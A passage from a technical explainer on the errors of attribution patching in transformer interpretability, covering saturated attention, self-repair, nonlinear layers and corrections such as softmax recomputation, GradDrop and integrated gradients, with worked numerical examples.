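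The comparison is less informative on the other two tasks, because the circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. It isn't surprising that different settings found different circuits when none of the circuits captured the behaviour. Some also had fewer than ten edges, so changing two or three would greatly alter the Jaccard index. Méloux and colleagues point out that their index treats all edges equally and could miss a stable core surrounded by edges that vary. They tentatively propose an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

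### Longer inputs and larger models

The tests mostly use one sentence or a short multiple-choice question as input, which is much shorter than the input in an incident review would be. Nobody has measured how far down the list the important components fall in an agent transcript of thousands of tokens.

There is little evidence on runs that differ by several tokens. Zhang and Wang say their framework focuses on single-token changes, although they did test 49 pairs in which one landmark replaces another, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They report the average absolute error for those pairs but not the size of the true effects, so their results show that their correction helped but not how accurate the plain estimates were. These studies also use metrics that score a short answer, usually one token. An incident metric may need the log-probability of a whole refusal or tool call,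 and its curvature could be quite different.

The largest model in any of these comparisons is Pythia-12B. The error didn't clearly grow with model size in Zhang and Wang's table, but their largest model has 9 billion parameters, so extrapolating to a frontier model would be a guess. The comparisons also include no mixture-of-experts models, in which a patch could change the routing in a way that the gradient doesn't predict.

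## Why does saturated attention hide components that matter?

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, attribution patching ranked many queries and keys too low because of softmax. A head's output changes in proportion to a change in one value vector, so the gradient gets this step exactly right. A query or key affects the output only through softmax, which is nearly flat where a position has almost all the attention weight or almost none. In these saturated regions the gradient is close to zero, even if a larger change to the query or key would have a large effect.

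### A saturated key in numbers

In the translation example, suppose one head at the last token attends strongly to words that suggest harm. A reviewer wants to know what would happen if the head's key at the position of "kill" took its value from the "stop" run. This patch changes a single score s at the last token and leaves the head's other scores there alone. If Z is the sum of exp(score) over the other positions, the weight on "kill" is

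w = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = s − log Z

When only one key varies, softmax is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its input x, which I'll call the score, is the key's raw score minus the combined score of the other positions. The curve's slope is w(1 − w), where w is the attention weight, so the slope is largest when w is 0.5 and close to zero when w is near 0 or 1.

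Suppose the attention score is 7 in the "kill" run and −1 in the "stop" run. The attention weight falls from 0.999 to 0.269, a true change of −0.730. The slope at 7 is about 0.0009, and the patch changes the score by −8, so the linear estimate is about −0.007, roughly a hundred times too small.

If the runs swap roles, the score starts at −1, where the slope is 0.197, and rises by 8. The estimated change in the attention weight is then 1.57, about twice the true change of 0.730. That estimate would put the weight at 1.84, but an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

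Suppose that moving all of the head's attention from "kill" to the other tokens would change the lean towards refusal by −5. The patch then has a true effect of about −3.65, more than a third of the total gap of −10 between the runs. But its estimated effect is −0.04, which would rank it below many components that hardly matter.

The table shows how the estimates change with the scores. It gives sizes only, without signs.

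| Scores in the two runs | True change in weight | Estimate with the first run as base | Estimate with the second run as base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 and −1 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 5 and −1 | 0.72 | 0.040 | 1.18 |
| 7 and −1 | 0.73 | 0.007 | 1.57 |
| 7 and −7 | 0.998 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Underestimates get worse much faster than overestimates. Once the attention weight is close to 1, each one-point increase in the attention score divides the slope by about 2.7, while the overestimate grows only in proportion to the distance. Overestimates also do less harm, because verification removes them.

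The choice of base run can therefore determine whether a reviewer sees this key. A reviewer looking for patches that remove the refusal will naturally use the incident run as the base, but the head attends almost entirely to "kill" in that run, so the analysis hides the key.

### Checking both directions

Estimating the effects in both directions takes only one more backward pass. A component whose two estimates differ greatly in size is worth testing with activation patching. The difference doesn't prove saturation, because the true effects can also differ between directions, as they do when either of two heads can trigger a refusal on its own.

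Agreement between the two estimates doesn't show that a component is unimportant either. In the last row of the table, the head puts almost all its attention on the position in one run and almost none in the other. Both runs are in flat parts of the curve, so both estimates are 0.013, nearly 80 times too small. A reviewer who looked only for disagreement would miss this change, the largest in the table.

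Another option is to take the gradient halfway between the two activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, did this while patching the whole residual stream at single positions in six small models. The midpoint gradient came closer to the true effect than the base gradient at 79 to 86 per cent of the places they patched, depending on the model. For scores of 7 and −1, it gives a change of 0.36, about half the true value. For 7 and −7 it gives 3.5, which is far too large, but the component would still be noticed. However, setting one component to its midpoint changes the run, so each component needs its own forward and backward pass. With thousands of components, this loses most of the computation that attribution patching saves.

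### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues fix the problem by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query at one position, the procedure has three steps.

1. Combine the query from the source run with the keys from the base run, and apply softmax to get the patched attention weights.
2. Subtract the base run's attention weights.
3. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

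Writing wⱼ for the base weight on position j, w′ⱼ for the patched weight and gⱼ for the gradient of the metric with respect to wⱼ:

estimated effect(query) = Σⱼ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ) · gⱼ

In the running example, let gⱼ be 6 for "kill" and 1 for every other token. Patching the key moves 0.730 of the attention weight from "kill" to the other tokens. The estimate is −0.730 × 6 + 0.730 × 1 = −3.65, which equals the true effect if the later layers respond linearly.

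Keys need more work because every query from the key's position onwards uses that key. The reviewer has to apply the same formula at each of those query positions and add up the results. The naive method recalculates a full set of weights for every pair of key and query, so the number of operations grows with the cube of the prompt's length.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. When only the key at position t changes, the weights on all the other positions shrink or grow by the same factor, so it is enough to calculate the new weight on t. The contribution from one query position is then

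(w′ₜ − wₜ) / (1 − wₜ) · (gₜ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σⱼ wⱼ · gⱼ

The average ḡ is the same for every key, so the number of operations grows only with the square of the prompt length. A 2,000-token prompt takes roughly 4 million operations per head instead of 8 billion.

Repairing the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes per pair of runs. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, it would add fewer than 20,000 passes to a total of 540,000.

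### What the repair fixes

Kramár and colleagues tested the repair on Pythia-12B with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, and plotted each attention component's true rank against its estimated rank. For many of the queries and keys that plain attribution patching had ranked too low, the patch substantially changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the errors. The repair removed many of these false negatives and helped more than the other correction they tested, which deals with effects that cancel. The plot covers one prompt pair and gives no count of the misses, so it is better evidence that the repair works than of how many errors would remain in an incident review. For attention components averaged over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching with this repair alone.

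The repair only covers the softmax that a component feeds directly. Suppose an MLP neuron in layer 3 helps build the key for "kill" in layer 10. Patching the neuron changes that key, but the neuron's estimate still depends on the gradient through the layer-10 softmax, which is close to zero. The repaired scores would rank the layer-10 key correctly but could still leave the neuron near the bottom of the list.

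A reviewer can solve this by scoring connections instead of components and recalculating the softmax for each connection into a query or key, but this takes far more compute. By Kramár and colleagues' formula, the recalculation multiplies the compute needed to score these connections by 8 for a 15-token prompt, and by about 144 for a 2,000-token prompt in a model with 8,192 numbers in the residual stream and 128 in each key. A reviewer could limit this to the few heads whose own scores are much larger with a recalculated softmax than without one.

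Kramár and colleagues mostly used the run that showed the behaviour as the base. When they swapped the two runs on a set of name sentences in Pythia-12B, the estimated ranks matched the true ranks notably less well, even with both of their corrections. They say they have no satisfactory explanation. A reviewer who computes estimates in both directions shouldn't assume that the corrected estimates are equally good in each.

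### Two positions with the same information

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another way attention can hide components that matter, which it calls attention self-repair. It happens when a head divides its attention between positions that contribute the same thing.

Their example has three positions with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If we remove the first score, softmax gives its weight to the second position, which also has a value of 1, so the output is still 1. The output also stays at 1 if we remove only the second score. If we remove both, all the weight goes to the third position and the output falls to 0.

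A prompt such as "How do I kill a process, and is it safe to kill it?" could produce this pattern. A head that responds to "kill" might split its attention between the two occurrences and pass on the same signal from each. The model's refusal may depend entirely on that signal, but the head's key at either occurrence would appear irrelevant.

The gradient vanishes here as well. Raising the score sⱼ raises its own weight at the rate wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) and lowers each other weight wₖ at the rate wₖwⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the metric with respect to the score is

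∂m/∂sⱼ = gⱼ · wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) − Σₖ gₖ · wₖwⱼ

where the sum covers every position k except j. Because the weights add up to 1, we can replace 1 − wⱼ with the sum of the other weights, which gives

∂m/∂sⱼ = wⱼ · Σₖ wₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

For the first position in the example, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. The gradient with respect to the attention weight is 1, but it becomes 0 when backpropagated through softmax. Increasing the first position's score shifts weight to it from the second position, and the resulting gain and loss in the metric cancel.

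The formula also gives a small gradient when the softmax is saturated, either because wⱼ is close to 0 or because wⱼ is close to 1 and the other weights are close to 0. With self-repair, the weights can be far from 0 and 1, but the gradient still vanishes because gⱼ − gₖ is close to 0 for every position that has much weight.

Real attention weights are never exactly zero, so Edin and colleagues prove a bound instead. Call a position negligible if its weight is at most some small number ε, and suppose all the other positions have equal gradients gⱼ. For any of those other positions, the size of the score's gradient is at most

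ε · wⱼ · Σₖ |gⱼ − gₖ|

where the sum covers only the negligible positions. The smaller ε is, the closer the gradient must be to zero. The proof doesn't require identical value vectors. Two positions can carry quite different information, as long as extra attention to either one would change the metric equally.

When the contributions are nearly equal, even the sign of a score's gradient can mislead. Suppose the two main positions have weights of 0.5 and gradients of 1 and 0.9. The first score then has a gradient of +0.025 and the second has −0.025, so the second position appears to work against refusal, even though both positions push towards it. Removing the second position alone would raise the head's contribution from 0.95 to 1, because the first position would take over its weight.

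### Why verification doesn't catch it

Activation patching shows that the estimate is wrong when the cause is saturation, but with self-repair it agrees with the estimate, because patching either key alone has almost no effect. The same problem arises when two heads can each trigger a refusal. Edin and colleagues compare it to Judea Pearl's firing squad, in which stopping only one of two soldiers doesn't save the prisoner. The softmax repair doesn't help, because it correctly calculates the near-zero effect of patching one key.

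A reviewer can still find the head by patching its query, since this changes all the scores at the last token. Suppose the three scores are 7, 7 and 0 in the base run, and the source run's query makes them all 0. The head's output falls from almost 1 to 0.67. The plain gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003, about a hundred times too small, but the repaired estimate gives the correct 0.33. Patching the query can therefore show that the head matters, even when patching either key alone doesn't show which words the head relied on.

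Patching in the opposite direction, from the incident run into the reference run, can sometimes show that the keys matter. Suppose the values are 1, 1 and 0 in both runs, but in the reference run the head attends only to the third position and outputs 0. Patching in the incident run's key at either of the first two positions could raise the output to almost 1. The plain gradient would probably miss this because those positions start with almost no weight, so the reviewer would need activation patching or the repaired estimate. If the values also differ between the runs, patching the keys alone may still show nothing.

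Patching every pair of positions is impractical because a 2,000-token prompt has about 2 million pairs per head. But a reviewer who already suspects a head can patch all ten pairs among the five positions that receive most of its attention.

### How common is self-repair?

Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined. The average ranged from 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They looked at the 1 per cent of attention weights with the largest estimated contributions, and counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients gⱼ, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean.

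These thresholds are arbitrary, and Edin and colleagues say they chose them only to get a countable set of examples. The counts therefore show that the pattern is common, but not how often it hides something that determines the model's answer.

For the cases they identified, they also compared the effect of removing the two largest attention scores at once to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In Llama-3.2-1B, on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum. They report similar results for other models and datasets.

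### Raising the temperature

Edin and colleagues address saturation by raising the softmax temperature in the backward pass. The temperature T divides every score before the exponential, so each weight is proportional to exp(sⱼ/T), and a higher temperature makes the weights more even. The forward pass runs as usual, but the backward pass recalculates the attention weights at a temperature of 2 and uses those to compute the gradient through softmax.

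With scores of 7, 7 and 0, the third position has a weight of only 0.0005 at the normal temperature. At a temperature of 2 it has 0.015. The third position contributes nothing to the metric, so the gradient formula now includes a larger difference between positions, and the gradient for each of the first two scores becomes about 32 times larger. (The factor is 16 if the calculation also divides by the temperature, as the exact derivative would.)

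The adjusted estimate is still inexact. If both scores fall by 7, the true drop in the output is 0.33. The estimates for the two positions add up to 0.003 with the ordinary gradient and at most 0.10 with the adjusted one. The adjustment is much better at ranking these two positions above irrelevant ones than at measuring their joint effect.

The experimental evidence also supports this. In the self-repair cases from Llama-3.2-1B, the adjusted gradients matched the effect of removing both scores more closely than ordinary gradients did, and Edin and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. No derivation guarantees this match. They developed the method by trying techniques and keeping those that best approximated joint removal, and they chose the temperature using results from Gemma-2-2B on two datasets, one of which was FEVER. The comparison also covers only two scores at a time, in cases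 they had selected as examples of self-repair.

The temperature adjustment is one of three corrections in Edin and colleagues' full method, along with those for normalisation and multiplicative layers. To measure what each contributes, they left out one at a time and checked how much a prediction changed when they removed the input tokens the method ranked highest. On BoolQ, a question-answering dataset, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.69 with the full method and 0.68 without the temperature adjustment. Leaving out either of the other two corrections reduced the score, to 0.36 in one case and 0.45 in the other.

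In other cases the temperature made more difference, sometimes for the worse. Removing it lowered the score for Qwen2.5-3B on a hate-speech dataset from 0.63 to 0.50, but raised the score for Qwen2.5-1.5B on FEVER from 0.51 to 0.62. These tests rank input tokens, but Edin and colleagues expect the results to apply to components too because the gradient calculations are the same. Correcting for self-repair seems to matter less than the other two corrections, even if self-repair is everywhere.

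The adjusted gradient also estimates a joint effect rather than the effect of a single change. Edin and colleagues point out that the joint effect is the right one only if the change under investigation would affect all the interacting scores, which their method assumes. If a reviewer asks whether the model would have answered had the user replaced only the first "kill", the reviewer needs the effect of that one change, which may be zero. To find out whether the refusal depended on the word at all, the reviewer needs the joint effect. Components found this way also need to be verified together, because activation patching would reject each one if it were tested alone.

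### How much of an effect goes through attention weights?

All these errors arise when a patch changes attention weights. A patch can also change what the heads pass on without changing the weights, and ordinary gradients approximate that effect better. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much each kind of change contributes by patching the whole residual stream at one position and layer, then repeating the patch with attention frozen. In the frozen run, every head from the next layer onwards uses its attention weights from the unpatched base run, so the patch can act only through the values, the MLPs and the residual stream itself.

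Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patches kept 90 per cent of their summed effect with attention frozen. They tested every second layer of six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, on 78 tasks that included grammatical agreement, sentiment and the name sentences. The sum covers 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region.

This suggests that errors in the attention gradients don't necessarily ruin the estimates for most patches of this kind. But a sum gives most weight to the largest effects and can hide individual places where attention accounts for nearly all of the effect. The paired inputs were also short, and many had the same sentence structure, which probably kept the attention patterns similar. The results could be quite different for a long agent transcript in which a head attends to the wrong tool result.

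The figure also gives little information about queries and keys, which affect the output only through attention weights, so freezing their own head's attention weights would remove their entire effect. A reviewer who wants to rank these components still needs the softmax repair, however small attention's share of the total is.

The result also doesn't carry over to patches along a single direction in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained such directions so that patching them would make the model give the source run's answer. Freezing attention removed 39 per cent of these directions' summed effect, compared with 10 per cent for the whole residual stream. The share varied widely by task. Medians for the six models ranged from 16 to 26 per cent on grammatical agreement and from 57 to 72 per cent on two other kinds of grammar task. A trained direction can make a later head attend more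 to a position, even where replacing the whole residual stream would leave that attention unchanged. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement for sparse-autoencoder latents, which are also single directions but aren't trained to have a large effect on the output.

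## What goes wrong in the other nonlinear layers?

A straight line also approximates transformer steps other than softmax badly. Like softmax, MLP activation functions have flat regions. Products of two activations can make the gradient count a change twice, and normalisation makes each component's effect depend on the size of everything else in the residual stream. Even small errors from these steps can hide a component whose effects on the metric nearly cancel.

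### Activation functions

An MLP neuron receives a number z, a weighted sum of the residual stream, and outputs f(z). In many models f is GELU, a smooth curve that approaches z when z is large and positive. When z is clearly negative, the neuron's output and the slope of f are both almost zero.

Suppose a neuron that responds to "stop" has an input of −3 in the incident run and 2 in the reference run. GELU converts these to outputs of −0.004 and 1.954, so patching the neuron raises its output by about 1.96. The slope at −3 is −0.012, which gives an estimate of 5 × −0.012 = −0.06. The estimate has the wrong sign, because GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, and its magnitude is more than 30 times too small. With the runs swapped, the estimate is −5.4 and the true change is −1.96.

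Both errors disappear if we score the neuron by its output instead of its input. The difference between the runs is then exactly 1.96, and only the rest of the network needs a linear approximation. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after f for this reason, which also explains why Zhang and Wang measured much smaller errors there.

Scoring the neuron at its output doesn't correct the scores of the components that feed it. If an attention head in an earlier layer switches the neuron on, the head's gradient still passes through f at −3, where the slope is almost zero. The head's score therefore leaves out nearly all of its effect through this neuron.

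A reviewer who scores connections can fix this the same way as for softmax. Kramár and colleagues suggest estimating how much the head changes z, applying f exactly, and multiplying the change in the neuron's output by the gradient at that point. This requires no extra multiplications if the connections lead to single neurons, but many more if they lead to whole MLP layers.

### Products of two activations

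Transformers multiply activations together in up to three places. Attention multiplies queries by keys to get scores, then multiplies the attention weights by the values. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also have gated MLPs, which compute two sets of numbers from the same input and multiply them entry by entry.

Edin and colleagues give an example in which a patch changes both the query and the key. An input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, so the attention score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180. The gradient adds the effect through the query with the key fixed at 15 (4 × 15 = 60) to the effect through the key with the query fixed at 12 (5 × 12 = 60), giving 120 per unit of X. The estimated drop is therefore 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true value.

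Their correction halves the gradient at each of the three kinds of product. It gives the correct drop of 180 here only because the source value is zero. The score is 20X². When X moves from 3 to a source value x, the true drop is 20(9 − x²), the plain estimate is 120(3 − x), and the halved estimate is 60(3 − x).

| Source value | True drop in score | Plain estimate | Halved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
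| −1 | 160 | 480 | 240 |
| 0 | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 160 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 2.9 | 11.8 | 12 | 6 |

The halved estimate is closer to the true drop when the source value is below 1.5 (half the base value), and the plain estimate is closer when it is above. When the two runs are nearly alike, the plain estimate is almost exact, so halving it introduces an error of a factor of two. Halving therefore works better when the source value is zero than when it comes from a closely matched reference run, where many activations change only a little.

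Halving also causes an error when a patch changes only one factor. If a reviewer patches the query from 12 to 0 and leaves the key at 15, the score falls by 180. The plain gradient gives 15 × 12 = 180, but halving gives 90. Edin and colleagues designed their method for joint effects, not for this kind of patch.

For single components, halving can distort the ranking as well as the sizes of the scores. A value vector affects its head's output through one product, with the attention weights. A query or key affects it through two, because the query-key product first changes the attention weights, which then multiply the values. Within the head, the method therefore halves a value's score once and a query's or key's score twice. On its own, this would push queries and keys further down the ranking, where they are often too low already.

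### Normalisation

Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream vector by a scale S proportional to its length. If a patch removes one component's contribution, the vector usually gets shorter. S then falls, so all the other contributions are larger after the division.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how much this makes up for a missing attention head. They start from the head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without going through any later component. They then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and define

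self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If the replacement removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

When only the final normalisation can respond to the patch, the change in the logit is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the scale before the patch and S′ the scale after it. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S is 2 per cent larger than S′. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A tiny change of scale has made up for more than half the loss, because it amplifies the entire logit, while the head supplied only a small part of it.

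This is another reason to use the logit difference as the metric. The rescaling multiplies the difference between the two logits, which is usually much smaller than either logit. If the difference is 4 in favor of refusal, the same rescaling would add only 0.08.

Rushing and Nanda replaced heads one at a time on up to a million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of training text. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families and sizes. On average, it made up for only part of the head's lost effect, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded that effect, so the model did better without the head.

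They attribute possibly 30 per cent of the self-repair to the final normalisation. When they replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M, which they picked as a clear example, with output from other text, the normalisation's scale fell on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. When they set the head's output to zero instead, the scale fell on all of those tokens. They trace another part to a few MLP neurons that erase what earlier components have written, and these neurons differ between prompts. A reviewer therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every head's effect by a fixed factor.

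### What freezing the scale leaves out

Self-repair is part of the true effect, because activation patching recomputes the normalisation. The gradient includes it to a first approximation, so it isn't an error in attribution patching. Edin and colleagues deliberately leave it out by treating S as a constant in the backward pass, which is called freezing the normalisation. This estimates what a component contributes before the rescaling offsets part of it.

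Freezing the scale removes every effect that goes through it, including effects that matter. Suppose a patch makes a head add a long vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores. If this raises the final scale by a third, the lean towards refusal falls from 4 to 3. Activation patching gives an effect of −1, but with the scale frozen, the estimate for this path is zero.

Whether freezing the scale brings the estimate closer to activation patching depends on the size of the patch. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the base vector is (1, 0) and the source vector is (0, 1), the correct output is (0, 1). Freezing the scale gives this output, whereas the ordinary linear estimate gives (1, 1).

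For a smaller change, from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), the correct output is (0.994, 0.110). The ordinary estimate is (1, 0.1), which is close. Freezing gives (0.9, 0.1), and its error is about eight times as large.

In this toy model, freezing is exact if the two vectors have the same length. With rare exceptions, it is also better when they point more than 60 degrees apart, but it is often worse when they are closer together. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect freezing to help when patching the entire residual stream, as Nanda had suggested, but generally not when patching single heads or neurons. They didn't test this on a real model.

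### Effects that nearly cancel

A head at the last token can affect the metric directly, by adding to the logits, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If these effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in estimating one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero.

Suppose a patch removes a head's direct push towards refusal, which changes the lean by −6. Later layers had been counteracting the head and now do so less, which changes the lean by +5.4, so the true effect is −0.6. The gradient estimates the direct part correctly but overestimates the indirect part by 10 per cent, at +5.94. The estimated effect is therefore −0.06, a tenth of the true effect. If the gradient instead underestimated the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimate would be −1.14, about twice the true effect, and the head would still be easy to find.

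Kramár and colleagues address this with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This removes every path through that layer and leaves the other paths unchanged. If the model has L layers, the score is

GradDrop score = (sum of the L absolute estimates) / (L − 1)

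The divisor is L − 1 because a component's estimate is always zero when the method drops its own layer.

In the example, suppose the model has 32 layers, the head is in layer 15, and its indirect effect goes through layers 20 and 25, with estimates of +3.96 and +1.98.

| Layer dropped | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Layer 20 | −6 + 1.98 = −4.02 |
| Layer 25 | −6 + 3.96 = −2.04 |
| Layer 15 (the head's own) | 0 |
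| Any of the other 29 layers | −0.06 |

The absolute values add up to 7.8, and dividing by 31 gives a score of 0.25. This is less than the true size of 0.6 but four times the plain estimate, so the head moves up the list. The improvement shrinks in deeper models, because more of the passes leave the cancellation in place. With 80 layers and everything else the same, the score would be 0.14.

GradDrop is only useful for ranking components, because its score has no sign and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. It can also raise a component's score when self-repair keeps the true effect close to zero. As with backup heads, a large gap between the score and the measured effect is a reason to patch the component again together with whatever compensates for it.

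On Pythia-12B with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated. To check whether cancellation had caused the low ranks, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect, but two of the three had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of their direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low rank too, it must have been between different indirect paths, which this ratio can't detect.

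### The cost of GradDrop

GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer. Reusing intermediate results cuts this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes for a model with L layers, because dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients in the layers after it. For the 80-layer model in the earlier compute estimate, that is about 40 backward passes, or 81 forward-pass equivalents per pair of runs. The total for 10,000 pairs is 810,000 forward-pass equivalents, compared with 540,000 for attribution patching and verification together.

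Averaging over many pairs makes GradDrop less necessary. Near-perfect cancellation depends on the exact sizes of the direct and indirect effects, which change with the prompt. If the same head had a direct effect of −6 and an indirect effect of +3 on another pair, a 10 per cent overestimate of the indirect effect would still give an estimate of −2.7. The average absolute estimate over the two pairs would be 1.38, which is high enough to notice.

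Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs, and they recommend it mainly for single pairs. It is therefore most useful for reviewing a one-off incident, when reviewers can spare the compute for the extra 81 forward-pass equivalents. It is also less useful for scoring connections, because the paths that cancel start with different connections and are scored separately.

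### Is the error local or downstream?

Zhang and Wang disagree with the explanations so far, which attribute the error to particular steps, such as a neuron's activation function or a head's softmax. They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that corrections aimed at a single step will therefore miss most of it.

The main evidence comes from MLP neurons scored at z, the value before the activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the metric as z changes was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), the curvature of the neuron's activation function. The correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″(z) produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

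This comparison is weaker than it looks, because f″(z) isn't all of what the activation function contributes. Let g be the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, and h its curvature with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the metric's curvature as z changes is

g · f″(z) + h · f′(z)²

The activation function contributes g · f″(z) to the metric's curvature, and the rest of the network contributes h · f′(z)². Zhang and Wang's formula for the local error uses f″(z) without g, so it can't show which of two neurons with the same f″(z) has more curvature from the activation function. For example, suppose two neurons both have an f″(z) of 0.5 and the later layers are perfectly linear, so that h is zero. If g is 0.1 for one neuron and 20 for the other, the metric's curvature is 0.05 for the first and 10 for the second, all of it from the activation function.

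A linear path passes on all of a neuron's local curvature, multiplied by the slope g. But Zhang and Wang also reason that little of this curvature should reach the output, because most of the path after the neuron is linear. The missing factor of g could account for much of the gap, the low correlation and the failed correction.

Their error measurements suggest that the activation function causes much of the error for these neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, the error fell from about 35 to 6 per cent when they scored neurons after f instead of before it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so if later layers caused most of the error, it should have stayed high. A second-order correction, which accounts for curvature, removed only 2 to 7 per cent of the remaining error.

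Zhang and Wang also found that existing corrections did little for neurons scored before f. In Pythia-410M, Kramár and colleagues' method reduced the error from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent, and Edin and colleagues' reduced it to 31.4 per cent. But the corrections Zhang and Wang tested target attention, products, normalisation and cancellation, not the neuron's own activation function, so the small improvement doesn't show that local corrections fail. Their version of GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes, so their result doesn't test the original layer-by-layer version.

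Their argument is much stronger for the outputs of attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a matrix multiplication, which is linear, so any error in estimating the effect of patching it must come from later steps. A patch may pass through dozens of the same softmaxes, activation functions, products and normalisations in those steps, so correcting any single one may not help much. The second-order correction reduced the median error for heads by 72 to 90 per cent, which fits this explanation.

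Zhang and Wang also measured how quickly the curvature changes along the path of a patch, which determines how much error remains after a second-order correction. In GPT-2 Small, the typical rate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if passing through more layers makes the response less regular. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend with depth, so a head's layer isn't a reliable guide to how far to trust its score.

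None of this contradicts Kramár and colleagues' explanation for queries and keys, because Zhang and Wang didn't measure the error for these components separately. The two studies also count errors differently, since Kramár and colleagues looked for individual components with large effects and very low ranks, while Zhang and Wang's curvature results describe typical neurons. A few keys whose effects are badly underestimated would hardly change a median over thousands of components, but one of them could cause an incident.

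## Which corrections exist, and what do they cost?

Recomputing the softmax for queries and keys fixes one kind of error, and GradDrop fixes another. Other corrections are meant to reduce error from any source by taking gradients at more points, changing the rules of the backward pass, estimating the curvature, or measuring a few effects exactly and adjusting the estimates of the rest.

Every correction to the gradient approximation is an alternative to activation patching, which measures a component's effect exactly in one forward pass. A correction that takes more compute than that per component is no use in an incident review, and this rules out some of the most accurate ones.

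### Averaging the gradient along the path

Attribution patching takes the slope of the metric once, at the base value. Integrated gradients takes it at several points between the base value and the source value, and uses the average:

estimated effect = (a₁ − a₀) · (1/S) Σₖ ∇m(a₀ + tₖ(a₁ − a₀))

Here S is the number of points, tₖ is how far along the path point k lies (from 0 to 1), and ∇m is the gradient. If only one component moves, the estimate approaches the true effect as S grows, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

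This works even when both runs are in flat parts of the curve, because some of the gradients are taken on the steep part between them. For the key whose score moves from 7 to −7, averaging the gradients at the midpoints of five equal steps gives a change in attention weight of 1.02, close to the true 0.998.

The compute depends on whether the components move one at a time or all together. Moving them one at a time takes a forward and a backward pass for every component at every point. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points take 10,240 passes of each kind for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task and call it infeasible. Activation patching would need 1,024 forward passes for the same heads, about a thirtieth of the compute, and the result would be exact.

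Moving all the components together takes one forward and one backward pass per point for the whole model. Five points plus the two ordinary runs take 17 forward-pass equivalents. Mueller and colleagues tested this version in their benchmark.

The two versions measure different things, as the earlier two-component model shows. Its metric is m = s + 0.1s², where s is a running total. Patching A moves s by −1, and patching B moves it by −4.

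| Component | True effect of patching it alone | Plain estimate | Integrated gradients, one at a time | Integrated gradients, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| B | −4.8 | −6.4 | −4.8 | −4.4 |
| Sum | −6.3 | −8.0 | −6.3 | −5.5 |

Patching A and B together changes the metric by −5.5, and their values in the last column add up to exactly that amount. A's value in that column is further from its true effect than the plain estimate is.

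A component's share of the joint effect is sometimes more useful than the effect of patching it alone. When either of two heads can trigger a refusal, moving one at a time gives both a score of zero, but moving them together gives each about half of the effect. This may help explain why integrated gradients does well on a benchmark that patches many edges at once.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's midpoint gradient is integrated gradients with a single point. They set the whole residual stream at one position to its midpoint and use the gradient there for every direction at that position. This gradient was closer to the true effect than the base gradient at most of the places they patched. A reviewer could use this method to score all the latents in one layer of a 2,000-token run with 2,000 forward and backward passes, however many latents there are. The scores would include some of the interactions between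 latents, because the latents all move halfway together.

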